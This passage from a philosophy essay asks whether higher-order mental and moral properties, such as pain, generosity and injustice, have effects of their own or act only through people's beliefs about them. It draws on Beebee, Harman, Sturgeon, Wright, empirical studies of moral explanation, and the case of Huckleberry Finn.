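In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. His answer has some content, because he attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to tiredness. But to have a dormitive virtue is just to have some property that causes sleep, so it is hard to see how the virtue itself could cause the sleep.

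The bullfighter's cape raises this difficulty too. To be provocative, in the relevant sense, is to have some property that makes bulls angry. That definition alone makes provocativeness seem the wrong sort of thing to have angered the bull, even if we don't point to the colour red as a rival cause. Block describes the difficulty as the question of whether higher-order properties can cause the effects "they are defined in terms of". The objection applies only to those effects and does not by itself rule out any others.

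Robert Rupert developed the point in 2006 as the "problem of metaphysically necessitated effects". Many philosophers follow David Hume in thinking that a cause must be distinct from its effect, so that the cause could have occurred without the effect. But if being in pain is partly a matter of being in a state that causes wincing, then "pain causes wincing" means something like "being in a state that causes wincing causes wincing". That sentence could hardly have been false, but it should be possible for a causal claim to be false.

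Beebee doubts that this is a serious problem for pain as philosophers usually define it. Pain can make someone swear, moan or leave quickly, depending on the person and the occasion. She would get away from someone who came at her with a needle in a pub, but she will sit still for a blood test. Sensible definitions also say that pain *typically* has certain effects. On a good day she can get through the blood test without wincing, though it hurts as much as ever. So there is no necessary connection between being in pain and any particular behaviour.

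### Beebee and the cat on the keyboard

Beebee thinks there is a similar but harder problem, which she calls the Causal Role Problem. It starts from David Lewis's account of events. When John says hello in a jaunty voice, Lewis would say that two events happen in the same place. One is a greeting that could have been less jaunty. The other is essentially jaunty, which means it had to be jaunty to be the event it is. Beebee takes a property to be causally relevant to an effect if an event that essentially has the property causes the effect.

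1. Some properties can't be essential to any event, because allowing them would create causes out of nothing. Jagbir smiles at Jake, and he smiles back. Jagbir has also done something that counts as "smiling or climbing Everest". If she had done neither, Jake would not have smiled. But nobody would say that her smiling-or-climbing-Everest was a cause of his smile.

2. Dispositions create the same trouble. A pillowcase on a washing line has a disposition to move exactly as it is moving now, in exactly this wind. If that disposition counted as a cause of the movement, in addition to the wind and the cloth, there would be a spare cause for nearly everything that happens. Beebee calls this double-counting.

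3. Properties such as "being a potential cause of the seminar next door" are no better. Sending the speaker an invitation had that property, but only the sending of the invitation helped to bring about the seminar.

4. Higher-order properties with causal definitions are too much like these to deserve different treatment. To show this, Beebee invents the property of being a letter-maker. A letter-maker is in some state that typically makes a letter appear on her screen and typically results in part from her presence at the computer. She has been a letter-maker for most of the last hour. Her cat, Fang, becomes one when he wanders across the desk looking for affection and puts a paw on the "k" key. If he had not been a letter-maker at that moment, no "k" would have appeared. But his being a letter-maker is clearly not what made it appear.

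5. Being in pain has the same kind of definition as being a letter-maker. If being a letter-maker is not causally relevant to the "k", then being in pain is not causally relevant to the wince.

Rupert's problem depended on a necessary connection between the property and the effect, but there isn't one here. Fang could have been a letter-maker and stepped on a different key, or stepped on the right key too lightly. Loosening the definition therefore doesn't help.

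Replies to the exclusion argument don't help either, although Beebee finds some of them convincing and favors Woodward's. These replies show that an effect can depend on a higher-order property as well as on its realizer. But the "k" depends on Fang's being a letter-maker in the same way. Anyone who tried to change whether Jagbir was smiling-or-climbing-Everest would do it by changing whether she smiled, so this property also passes Woodward's test. The test needs to be restricted to certain properties, and Beebee suspects that any reasonable restriction that excludes letter-makers will also exclude pain.

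Louise Antony argues that words for mental states support reliable generalisations, and that this is a sign that they pick out properties with a place in the laws of nature. Beebee replies that "hallucinogen" and "fatal" also support reliable generalisations. For example, people who have fatal accidents always die, but only because "fatal" means causing death.

Beebee accepts that her argument may not be decisive. It works by comparison, and a critic could deny that pain resembles a letter-maker in the relevant way. But it seems to put the burden on the critic to say what the difference is.

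### Is it so bad if mental properties have no effects?

Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental properties have no effects, and most philosophers think it must be avoided. Beebee thinks her version is fairly harmless. Explanations that mention pain would still be informative, and mental *events* would still have effects. If Jill turns down the lights because of a headache, some event in her brain caused her to do it, and that event was a headache. Beebee denies only that the event had this effect by virtue of being a headache.

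People could also still influence one another in the usual ways. In another of her examples, Sally thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. Nobody can hurry her up by adjusting her brain cells directly, but a friend can show her the timetable, which changes what she believes and so changes her brain. Someone who has just seen a hit-and-run and needs to write down the number plate will ask for something to write with, and either a pencil or a biro will do. The request makes sense even if "being a writing implement" causes nothing.

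Some philosophers would object that explaining what people do requires mental causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Donald Davidson and Alfred Mele as holding this view, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Carl Ginet as disagreeing. Beebee's view partly meets the objection because it still allows mental events to cause behaviour. Ruth's pang of distress was a generous impulse, and it led her to give the money. If her friend meant only that some generous impulse of hers was the cause, the friend was right.

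But this result doesn't support the belief-only claim. Sally's belief about the train is one of Beebee's examples of a mental property that has no effects as such. If Ruth's generosity has no effects as such, neither does her belief that she is generous. And if the belief counts as a cause because some event in Ruth's brain was an instance of it and had effects, her generosity should also count as a cause if some event was an instance of it and had effects.

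### The sleeping pill that works by reputation

The root of the belief-only claim is an exception to these arguments that is sometimes attributed to Block. A pill's being soporific may be idle in the ordinary case, where the chemistry brings on sleep. But suppose the person taking the pill knows that it is soporific, and this belief makes them drowsy before the drug has had time to work. The pill's being soporific then seems to have had an effect after all:

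```
chemistry                                                →  sleep
being soporific  →  belief that the pill is soporific    →  sleep
```

This is an attractive idea, because the patient is responding to what all sleeping pills have in common. Most patients know nothing about the chemistry. If the pharmacist had handed over diazepam instead of phenobarbital, the patient would have had the same belief and felt the same drowsiness. And although the effect is still sleep, it comes about in a way that the definition doesn't mention. (The definition needs some care here. A convincing sugar pill also has a property that causes sleep, namely its appearance, so if the definition is to leave sugar pills out, it has to exclude effects that come about through the taker's beliefs.)

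The example differs from an ordinary placebo. Clark says in *Placebo Paradox* that if my belief that I will get better is what makes me better, then the belief cures me and "the pill drops out of the picture". A sugar pill isn't soporific, so its being soporific can't have caused anything. For the exception to work, the pill has to be a real sleeping pill, and the patient has to believe that it is one partly because it is. Evidence that sugar pills help people sleep would show that the belief can cause sleep, but not that being soporific can cause the belief.

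That link from the property to the belief raises the same difficulty as Ruth's learning from her conduct that she is fair. Doctors presumably learned that the pill was soporific by watching people fall asleep after taking it. If only the chemistry put those people to sleep, as Kim's reasoning implies, the pill's being soporific didn't help produce the doctors' belief or the patient's. Beebee's reasoning leads to the same result, because a property that can't be essential to any event can't be causally relevant to anything, including a belief.

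The narrower objection that a property can't cause the effects in its own definition does leave room for the exception. But it leaves room for a great deal more:

| Argument | Effects through beliefs about the property | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| The exclusion argument | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A property can't cause the effects that define it | Allowed, unless the definition mentions them | Allowed, unless the definition mentions them |
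| The Causal Role Problem | Ruled out | Ruled out |

None of these arguments allows effects through beliefs while ruling out all other effects. That would require the further premise that only a mind with a belief about a property can respond to what the property's realizers have in common. The heated flask seems to be a counterexample, since it has no beliefs about temperature but would have cracked at that temperature whichever molecules had struck it.

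### Do placebos need a belief?

Even in medicine, such effects probably don't always depend on the relevant belief, though some seem to. Moerman's *Explanatory Mechanisms for Placebo Effects* describes a study in which two groups followed the same ten-week exercise programme. The researchers told one group that it would improve their aerobic capacity, and told the other that it would also improve their psychological wellbeing. Both groups became fitter, but only the second gained in self-esteem. The natural explanation is that the second group gained self-esteem because they had been led to expect a psychological benefit.

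Other cases are harder to explain in this way. *Placebo, Naturalism and Propositionality* cites studies in which the colour of a tablet or its packaging affected how well patients did. It seems unlikely that all these patients believed blue pills were better than white ones for their complaint. Pavlovian conditioning does not explain all the results either. In some trials patients had no earlier chance to be conditioned, and in others the same conditioning produced different results in different cultures.

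The note endorses Moerman's proposal that people respond to what a treatment *means* to them, often because of the culture they grew up in. For example, a patient may find someone's warm hand on theirs comforting without believing that it is an act of compassion, or that compassion is good for the sick.

Clark holds that a placebo works through the false belief that it has healing properties of its own. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Why I Take Fake Pills* reports that researchers have found that placebos seem to work well even when nobody tries to deceive the patient. This counts against Clark's explanation. It is weaker evidence against the role of belief in general, since a patient who knows that a pill is a placebo may still believe that placebos help.

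The colour studies are better evidence that a belief isn't needed, but they have limits too. A patient who would never say that blue pills are calming might still vaguely expect them to be, and some philosophers would call that a belief. The patients were also responding to a colour, which is not a higher-order property of the relevant kind. So the studies don't show that a pill's being soporific can bring on sleep when nobody has a belief about it. They do suggest that people's associations with a pill can affect them without first becoming a belief about what the pill does, which makes the sleeping pill a less reliable model for how values work.

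### Is "because she is generous" like "because it is soporific"?

How far the dormitive virtue objection applies to Ruth depends on what generosity is. On a narrow definition, being generous is just having some trait that leads a person to give money to people who need it. The friend's explanation would then be much like the medical candidate's. It would rule out that Ruth was trying to impress someone or repaying a debt, but it would not identify anything further that led her to give.

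Few people use the word so narrowly. A generous person typically also gives up time, praises rivals' work, forgives small debts, and is pleased when others do well. None of this is guaranteed on a given occasion. Ruth could have been just as generous but given her neighbour nothing because she was short of money that month or hadn't heard about the flood. On this wider definition, the £300 is a contingent result of her generosity, so Rupert's problem does not arise.

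A remark of Pettit's, which Beebee discusses, shows what the wider definition adds. Pettit agrees that a simple disposition, such as being soluble, can't cause the one effect that defines it. But he thinks a state with many typical causes and effects is different, because mentioning it connects the effect in question with all the others. When the friend says that Ruth gave because she is generous, the friend suggests that whatever leads Ruth to praise her rivals and forgive debts also led her to help her neighbour. That could easily be false. Ruth might be generous in the rest of her life but have given the money because the burst pipe was hers and she was afraid of being sued.

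Beebee would answer that contingency isn't enough, since a letter-maker doesn't always produce a particular letter either. This seems right, but the two cases differ. If we learn that Fang is a letter-maker, we can predict only letters. But from Ruth's praise of her rivals we may be able to predict that she will help her neighbours, even though the meaning of the word "generous" doesn't guarantee that people who do one will do the other. Psychologists would have to find out whether they do. If the various kinds of generous behaviour turned out to be largely unrelated, generosity would look much more like Beebee's invented property.

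Even if they do go together, Beebee can reply that Ruth's generous acts are tied together by her distress at other people's troubles, and her brother's by his pleasure in giving. The two patterns match because people apply the word "generous" only to patterns that match. So the wider definition does more to defend the friend's explanation than to show that generosity is a cause in addition to its realizers. It will probably satisfy people who already accept a difference-making account of causation, but not those who share Beebee's worry about double-counting.

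But on either definition, being generous doesn't include believing that one is generous. If Ruth's generosity can cause that belief because the belief isn't part of generosity, then by the same reasoning it can have other effects that the definition leaves out. It might leave her short of money or make her children less possessive about their toys, and neither effect requires anyone to have an opinion about her character.

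## Do moral facts change events only through people's moral beliefs?

Philosophers have argued about whether moral facts, such as the wrongness of an act or the injustice of a government, have any effects. One familiar view is that people's beliefs produce all the effects attributed to moral facts. A common way to argue for this view is to take an explanation that mentions a moral fact and replace the fact with somebody's belief.

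### The burning cat and the vapour trail

Gilbert Harman began the modern debate in 1977 by comparing two observations, retold in Cline's *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (2015). Jane sees Albert pour petrol over a cat and set it alight for fun, and immediately believes that he has done something wrong. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and immediately believes that a proton has gone by. We have to mention the proton to explain the physicist's belief, but Harman suggests that we only have to mention Jane's moral outlook and what she thinks Albert is doing to explain hers, because these would have led her to judge the act wrong whether or not it was.

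Harman did not deny that there are moral facts. He thought moral properties are the same as certain descriptive properties and can therefore explain things. As Sinclair notes, the challenge strictly applies only to some views on which moral properties can't be reduced to descriptive ones.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that the comparison is unfair because Harman assumes that the physicist's theory of particles is roughly true but doesn't assume the same of Jane's moral views. If the physicist's theory were badly wrong, we wouldn't need protons to explain her belief either. Suppose Jane is roughly right about morality, so that burning cats for fun is wrong. Two acts can't differ in whether they are wrong without differing in some other way too. For Albert's act not to be wrong, he would have had to do something else, such as pour water on the cat to clean its fur. If Jane had seen that, she wouldn't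 have thought it wrong. So her belief does depend on whether the act is wrong.

This is a good reply to the claim that Jane would have had the same belief regardless. But Slutsky (2001), in *Causally Inefficacious Moral Properties*, points out that changing the act from burning to washing removes the flames as well as the wrongness, and Jane may have been responding only to the flames. To find out whether the wrongness made a difference, we would have to remove it without removing the burning, and Sturgeon's own argument implies that we can't. Slutsky concludes that Sturgeon's test can't be carried out on most moral properties, so they neither pass nor fail it.

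### Honesty, apartheid and Hitler

Sturgeon and his allies have given many other examples. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord says that honesty engenders trust and that kindness encourages friendship. David Brink says that racial oppression caused political instability and protest in apartheid South Africa. Sturgeon says that Hitler oversaw the deaths of millions because he was morally depraved. He also says that a man called Woodworth saw to his own comfort instead of organising a proper search for missing people because he was "no damn good".

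Anti-explanationists can often answer by replacing the moral property with a belief or perception. As Cline reports, Brian Leiter denies that honesty explains trust any better than the *perception* of honesty does, and Warren Quinn makes a similar move. Simon Blackburn prefers psychological explanations that mention people's attitudes to social arrangements and to how others behave. Applied to three of the examples, the move looks like this:

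| Moral explanation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| People trusted her because she was honest | People trusted her because they thought she was honest |
| People protested because the regime was unjust | People protested because they thought the regime was unjust |
| Hitler had millions killed because he was depraved | None that is plausible |

The first replacement is persuasive. A con man with an open face may win more trust than an honest woman who can't look anyone in the eye. Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, adds that people often trust those who have deceived them before. Americans trusted their leaders during the Persian Gulf War despite Vietnam and Watergate. Leiter would prefer an explanation of trust that covers these cases too.

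Honesty can still be a cause of trust even if trust has other causes, just as matches can start fires even though lightning can too. Honest people normally seem honest partly because they are. Cline finds such replies somewhat strained. If someone asks why people thought there was racial oppression in South Africa, a natural answer is that there was.

People may also rely on someone because of that person's honesty without having any view about it. A driver might keep going back to the same garage because her car has stopped breaking down. The mechanic has been replacing worn parts that a less honest mechanic would have charged for and left in place, but the driver has never wondered whether he is honest. Leiter could correctly say that the good repairs brought her back, but they may have been good because the mechanic is honest.

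The third example is different because Hitler presumably didn't believe he was depraved, and his conduct would be even harder to understand if he had acted on that belief. Leiter objects that "he was morally depraved" repeats what it was meant to explain. He would take it as a bit of a joke, and he contrasts it with Erik Erikson's detailed psychological account. People make the same complaint about saying that opium causes sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". The complaint may be fair, but it doesn't concern beliefs. So replacing moral facts with moral beliefs works best for explaining how people respond to somebody else's character, or to a government. It works much less well for explaining what people do because of their own character, since someone can be cruel or kind without thinking so.

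### What ice does to a pond

Harman asked whether moral facts help to explain moral beliefs, while Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, asks whether they help to explain anything else. In the earlier book *Truth and Objectivity*, Wright calls this a matter of "cosmological role". A kind of fact has a wide cosmological role if it helps to explain many sorts of things in ways that don't go through our attitudes to it.

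Wright's example is the ice on a frozen pond, which has four kinds of effects. The table lists them next to some possible effects of a made-up injustice, in which a landlord seizes most of a village's grain.

| Kind of effect | Ice on the pond | Seizure of the grain |
|---|---|---|
| On beliefs | Someone sees the ice and believes that the pond is frozen | Villagers believe that the landlord has wronged them |
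| On creatures without concepts | Goldfish gather near the bottom | The villagers' goats grow thin |
| On people as physical beings | Someone steps onto the ice and falls | Villagers fall ill |
| On inanimate things | A thermometer on the surface reads zero | Terraces wash away because nobody has the strength to repair them |

Wright thinks that moral facts have effects only of the first kind, unless somebody's awareness of the moral fact comes in between. *Truth in Ethics* uses the example of the fact that certain circumstances place a person under an obligation. It is hard to think of anything that happens to a goldfish or a thermometer because of an obligation that nobody has noticed. Wright also thinks that moral facts are not the sort of facts that could have such effects.

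Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, suggests that if a moral fact explains something like a social trend, it arguably does so by influencing people's moral beliefs. This is very close to the belief-only claim, applied to moral facts.

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and they tend to treat moral beliefs as something like photographs of those facts, or wax impressions of a key. A key that can mark wax can also open a lock and weigh down a pocket. Wright therefore cares whether moral facts can have effects besides moral beliefs. If they couldn't, the comparison would be much less convincing. Wright doesn't conclude that moral beliefs are false. Wright recommends that anti-realists count a moral judgement as true if people can justify it by the standards of moral thinking and no further information or reflection would undermine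 that justification.

An obligation is a favourable example for Wright, though. Injustice seems to have possible effects in all four rows, and nobody would say that goats grow thin only because someone has moral opinions. But the loss of the grain seems enough to explain the thin goats, the illness and the ruined terraces, so whether injustice passes Wright's test depends on whether we attribute these effects to the injustice or to the shortage. Wright accepts that the argument needn't trouble a realist who identifies moral facts with natural facts. If the injustice just is the seizure of the grain in those circumstances, then it did make the goats thin.

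### Was it the injustice or the hunger?

The two replies in Sinclair's footnote face the same difficulty. The first was that injustice may provoke violence even among people who have no concept of justice. But if the villagers have no such concept and break into the landlord's barn, an opponent can say they did it because they were hungry.

We can test this by comparing the village with a second one that loses the same amount of grain to a drought. If the people there would break into the barn just as readily, hunger explains the break-in and the injustice added nothing. If they wouldn't, hunger isn't the whole explanation. But the opponent can then point to another cause, such as the sight of the landlord's men loading the carts. A third village might watch the same carts take the same grain as a tax that everyone there had agreed to, and do nothing. The opponent will then attribute the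 difference to whether there had been an agreement.

The opponent can always give an answer like these, for the reason Sturgeon gave about Albert and the cat. An unjust seizure must also differ from a just one in some other way, and the opponent can cite that difference. Sturgeon objects, much as Block does to the exclusion argument, that the same reasoning would imply that psychological states and even DNA have no effects. If Sturgeon is right, the villagers are a counterexample to the belief-only claim about injustice, because they have beliefs about the grain and the carts but none about whether anything was unjust.

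Slutsky tries to deal with this problem by describing two farming societies that have different histories but are physically the same at a certain time. In one, a few rich owners hired struggling workers on voluntary contracts, with long hours and little pay. The workers became seriously ill and the land was exhausted. The owners had enough medicine and seed to save everyone but had never agreed to share it. When their castle burned down, they moved on and left the workers to die. In the other society, the farmers voted to share what little they had, but their storage sheds burned down, the weather was bad, and they too fell ill. By the time the societies are physically the same, everyone in both lies barely conscious, in the same positions and on the same scorched ground, and fever has destroyed any memories that might have differed.

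Many people would say that one scene is the result of an injustice and the other is only a tragedy. Now suppose that two visitors, who share John Rawls's view that fairness requires a fairly equal distribution, saw one society each while it was still working. Both set out to return, but they get lost, and each arrives at the other's society without realising it. Slutsky sets out what we should expect:

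| Where the visitor is | Where she thinks she is | If the moral difference has no effect | If the moral difference has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited society | Sharing society | She praises the farmers' efforts | She praises them less, or protests |
| Sharing society | Exploited society | She condemns the owners | She condemns them less, or gives praise |

Slutsky calls the outcome an empirical question, but thinks it plausible that moral properties would always fail this test. This seems right, since neither visitor could detect her mistake from what is in front of her. A similar point applies to money. In an example Slutsky takes from Fred Dretske, a cashier accepts a $100 note because it looks genuine, and a perfect forgery would buy just as much.

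However, injustice could hardly pass the test in this case, because every trace of the difference has disappeared by the time the visitors return. Real injustices usually leave traces, such as debts, injuries, empty barns and people who remember. Slutsky replies that if the physical conditions and the visitor's psychology explain everything at the later time, it is unclear why they shouldn't have explained everything earlier too. But at the earlier time there was something unjust for her to see, since the owners had medicine and the workers next door were going without it.

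A more serious problem is that the test holds the visitors' beliefs fixed, which is like holding the amount of tar constant in a study of smoking. The result Slutsky expects would be evidence that injustice doesn't affect the visitors directly, but it couldn't show whether injustice has an effect through their beliefs.

### What made people think it was unjust?

Sinclair's second reply applies even if beliefs always come in between. The injustice would still explain the protest as long as it helped to explain why people saw the situation as unjust. Here the opponent can use the deprivation again, but at an earlier step:

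```
Sinclair's reply:   injustice    →  belief that it is unjust  →  protest
The rejoinder:      deprivation  →  belief that it is unjust  →  protest
```

This version of the rejoinder is somewhat persuasive. If someone asks why black South Africans thought apartheid was unjust, a historian could answer by describing where the law let them live, what work they could do and what they earned. The answer might seem complete without adding that these restrictions *were* unjust.

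But a defender of the belief-only claim can't accept the rejoinder. Without a causal link from injustice to belief, as in Ruth's case, only the idleness claim is left, which suits a more thorough anti-explanationist such as Leiter. The defender would have to explain why the deprivation alone accounts for hunger, while the deprivation and the injustice together account for beliefs.

Brink's discussion of South Africa suggests one possible explanation. He says that slightly different social, economic and legal restrictions would have been just as oppressive and would also have provoked protest. He thinks all these restrictions have in common is that they amount to racial oppression. Jackson and Pettit's program explanations, like the one about the heated flask, follow the same pattern. A defender of the belief-only claim could reply that perhaps each set of restrictions would have provoked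 protest because people would have recognised it as unjust. If so, the injustice made a difference because people could see what the restrictions had in common.

This is probably the best case for the belief-only claim about injustice. It isn't conclusive, because the various laws might have had the same result even if no one had recognized them as unjust. Any of them might have left many people poor, crowded together and with little to lose. Both explanations could be partly right, and then injustice would have some effects through beliefs about it and some in other ways.

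A similar dispute concerns the end of slavery. Joshua Cohen argues that the injustice of slavery had effects beyond those of people's belief that slavery was wrong, and that it partly explains their moral convictions. Leiter objects that partly explaining those convictions is not enough, and that the injustice must be part of the *best* explanation. That may be the right standard for showing that moral facts exist, but something can be a cause without being part of the best explanation. For example, a historian might leave the weather out of the best short account of why a battle was lost, even though mud slowed the cavalry.

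### How injustice might lead to reform

Neither Brink nor Cohen needs to say that a moral fact reaches out and changes a law by itself. They do need some account of the steps in between. Lewry, Tsai and Lombrozo (2024), in *Are ethical explanations explanatory?*, summarise a mechanism that Andrés Luco has proposed. Unjust conditions sometimes make a society unhappy, the unhappiness can lead to unrest, and the unrest can lead to activism that aims to remove the injustice. A rival account, which they associate with Leiter, says that social changes come only from widespread changes in what people believe:

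```
Luco:   injustice  →  unhappiness  →  unrest  →  activism  →  reform
Rival:  change in moral beliefs    →  activism  →  reform
```

The two accounts differ most clearly over what happens before anyone has a moral opinion about the practice. On Luco's account, an injustice can already be making people miserable and restless at that stage, so the process needn't start with beliefs about justice. Those beliefs probably come in later, since it is hard to campaign against an injustice without thinking that it is one.

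Sturgeon gives an example that fits Luco's account. He suggests that opposition to slavery grew in the United States between the Revolutionary War and the Civil War because slavery had become more oppressive. If only moral beliefs mattered, opposition could have grown just as much without any change in how slaveholders treated people. If Sturgeon is right about the history, the example supports a role for oppression, though an anti-explanationist will again say that specific cruelties, rather than oppression itself, caused the opposition to grow.

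Leiter says that standard histories of the end of segregation emphasise three causes. Black Southerners had moved north in large numbers, which created congressional districts where they had real political power. Black veterans of the Second World War found that segregation stood in the way of the education and other benefits that the GI Bill offered, and veterans like these, along with black trade unionists, later led much of the local civil rights movement. The third cause, which Leiter considers the most important, was that segregation was making it harder for the United States to win support in Africa and Asia during the Cold War.

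As Leiter argues, none of these causes is the wrongness of segregation. But they don't fit the rival account very well either, because none is simply a change in moral opinion. The second looks much like Luco's mechanism, since segregation frustrated people who then organised against it. Peter Railton describes a similar process, in which people whose interests a society denies form common values and put pressure on its practices. The history is some evidence that unjust arrangements can help to bring about their own end before most people have changed their minds about them. Whether their injustice is itself a cause is the same philosophical question as before, which more historical evidence won't settle.

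### Good explanations without moral facts

Sinclair accepts the explanations but denies that they establish moral realism, because a word can be useful in an explanation without referring to a property. By mentioning injustice, for instance, we can convey that a rebellion wasn't the work of paid troublemakers.

He gives the example of David, who says that protests in South Africa resulted from the injustice of the regime. According to expressivists, David uses "unjust" to express disapproval, not to describe a moral property. But he consistently disapproves of certain kinds of political and economic arrangements. Anyone who knows his standards can work out that the regime had at least one of several ordinary features, and can learn from his remark that any of them would have led to protest. David's explanation is therefore good, even though only the ordinary features caused the protests.

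Sinclair aims to show that this reading is available, which is enough to block an argument from good moral explanations to realism. He suggests that realists might look for people who give moral explanations but are completely indifferent to morality, since it would be hard to say that such people were expressing approval or disapproval. His two replies therefore defend the practice of explaining things by injustice, but they don't show that injustice is a cause in addition to hunger, low wages and the rest.

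Cline's objection bears more directly on an agent's values. Philosophers distinguish "thin" moral words such as "good" and "wrong", which only evaluate, from "thick" ones such as "honest", "kind" and "oppressive", which also describe. Väyrynen argues that people who use a thick word merely assume that they share an evaluation, and that praise or blame isn't part of what the word means. If someone calls a stage show lewd and a friend answers that it isn't, the friend normally means that the show isn't explicit enough to be lewd, not that there is nothing bad about explicit shows.

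If Väyrynen is right, Cline argues, then "honesty engenders trust" may be perfectly true, but it is no more a moral explanation than "heat melts butter" is. It mentions a trait that most people happen to admire. Explanations that use thin words are clearly moral, but they tend to be poor. "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" says much less than "her selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize". There are many ways of being good, and most of them don't win prizes. (Brink originally wrote of "racial oppression" in South Africa. Sinclair changes this to "injustice", which makes the explanation more obviously moral but gives the reader less information.)

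Väyrynen's view is controversial, as Cline admits. But Cline's argument shows why conclusions about moral facts may not apply to people's values. Suppose Harman and Wright are right, and the goodness of honesty affects events only through somebody's belief that honesty is good. Ruth's honesty could still affect what she tells a client about an invoice, because her honesty is a psychological trait, distinct from its goodness. Likewise, examples in which honesty or kindness has effects of its own don't show that goodness does.

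### Do people take "because it is wrong" literally?

Both sides in this debate rely on which explanations sound good. Anti-explanationists sometimes suggest that when people explain a reform by saying the old practice was wrong, they just mean that people came to believe it was wrong. Lewry and colleagues tested this idea in the first two of four online studies, all with U.S. participants.

In the first study, the researchers assigned each of 220 participants one social change: the abolition of slavery, votes for women, same-sex marriage or the possible abolition of the death penalty. Participants rated four explanations of that change from 1 (poor) to 7 (good). For votes for women, one explanation was that denying women the vote is morally wrong, and another was that people came to believe this. A third was that the First World War let more women take over men's jobs and have a public voice.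 The fourth was the circular explanation that it became legal for women to vote.

Participants rated explanations that mentioned only wrongness 3.90 on average, just below the midpoint of the scale, and circular explanations 2.69. They rated explanations that cited moral beliefs about the same as those that mentioned only wrongness, and rated social and historical explanations highest. So people seem to have found "because it is wrong" a middling explanation.

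Participants also said whether they thought humanity advances morally and whether they thought there are moral truths that people can be mistaken about. Those who believed in moral progress and moral truths tended to rate "because it is wrong" higher. The same beliefs didn't predict ratings of "because people came to believe it was wrong", and the difference between the two patterns was statistically significant for all three measures. This difference would be hard to understand if the first explanation were only a shorter way of giving the second.

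The relationships were weak, though. Lewry and Lombrozo report correlations of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.29 from the same data in *Ethical Explanations*, so each measure accounted for about 2 to 8 per cent of the variation in ratings.

The second study repeated the test with different questions and 293 new participants, who rated how satisfying the explanations were. "Because it is wrong" averaged 4.31, against 2.38 for the circular explanations. Belief in moral progress again predicted higher ratings, as did belief in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks and belief in moral facts that depend on God. Belief that morality is independent of culture did not predict higher ratings. None of these measures predicted how people rated the explanations in terms of moral beliefs, though the researchers are rightly cautious about drawing strong conclusions from the lack of a relationship.

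In the other two studies, the researchers looked at what people infer about someone who gives a moral explanation. In the third study, 513 participants read about a character who predicted a reform, such as the end of the death penalty. Participants thought he was slightly more likely to believe in moral progress if he said the reform would happen because the practice was wrong than if he mentioned social and economic pressures (3.86 against 3.61 on a five-point scale). They also thought he was slightly more likely to believe in objective moral facts (3.85 against 3.57).

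In the fourth study, which had 328 participants, one character said only that the practice was wrong, without using this to explain anything. Participants rated that character's belief in moral progress at 3.33, compared with 4.17 for the character who gave the moral explanation. So they were responding to the explanation as well as to the moral opinion.

These experiments measure people's judgements about explanations, not the causes of social change. People can find a false explanation satisfying, and no survey could show that the wrongness of denying women the vote helped them win it. The results also don't show that people reject the belief-only claim. Someone might think that denying women the vote was wrong, that people gradually came to see this, and that the law changed as a result. They would accept "because it is wrong" as a real explanation, partly because they believed in moral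 truths and moral progress, but they would also think that the wrongness affected the law only through people's beliefs about it.

All four studies were about changes in society. Lewry and colleagues don't know whether the results would hold for one person's action, such as returning a lost wallet "because it was the right thing to do". In that case the explanation seems more likely to be shorthand for a belief, because anyone who gives it probably means that the person returned the wallet after deciding it was right.

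## Can an agent act from a value it does not believe it has?

Someone who returns a lost wallet has usually decided that returning it is right. But people sometimes do good things without any opinion about whether the act is right, and a few do them while thinking the act is wrong. If their values lead them to act in these cases, it is hard to see how a belief about those values could move them.

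Philosophers who discuss such cases, though, mostly ask whether the person believes "This is right." The belief-only claim requires a belief about the person's own values, such as "I am kind" or "I care about him." Someone could easily have one kind of belief without the other, so it matters which is missing.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among people who accept slavery, and he feels so guilty about helping Jim that he paddles off in a canoe to report him. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He goes back to the raft feeling that he has done wrong.

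Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's dilemma over turning Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can think of several reasons to turn Jim in, one being that Jim's owner has never harmed Huck, but he has no arguments against it. When Jim calls him his only friend, Huck slows down and a little later feels sick, but he doesn't consider what friends owe each other. For Bennett, sympathy is a feeling for somebody in trouble, not a judgement about what to do.

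In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly gives Huck more credit than this. Talking to Jim on the raft has given Huck the impression that Jim is a person like himself, although he never thinks it through. At one point he finds himself apologising to Jim. Arpaly compares him with people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when someone of another race appears. Huck's reactions, by contrast, are better than his opinions. According to Arpaly, he doesn't believe that he is doing right "anywhere in his head".

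On this reading, Huck also seems to lack the belief that the belief-only claim requires. He thinks of himself as a weak boy who had a bad start in life, not as kind or as someone who values Jim's freedom. He presumably knows that he likes Jim, which may be the nearest thing to the missing belief. But he doesn't reason from that knowledge, and just finds that he can't speak.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, thinks the case is much less clear. When Twain later read the episode aloud on a world tour, he added lines in which Huck, on his way to report Jim, says he can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton concludes that when Huck lies to the slave hunters, he has no settled judgement for his action to conflict with. Holton also doubts that people often respond to moral reasons without being aware of it. Sympathy normally brings a moral belief with it, much as seeing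 something normally makes us believe it is there. We can reject the belief, as we can with an optical illusion, but we still feel the conflict.

If Holton is right, Huck had some inkling that protecting Jim was good. That gives the belief-only claim only limited support, because the inkling is about protecting Jim, not about what Huck values. Holton also suggests that sympathy can change what someone does and that their moral views may then shift to match. In that case, the sympathy affects what they do before they have the belief.

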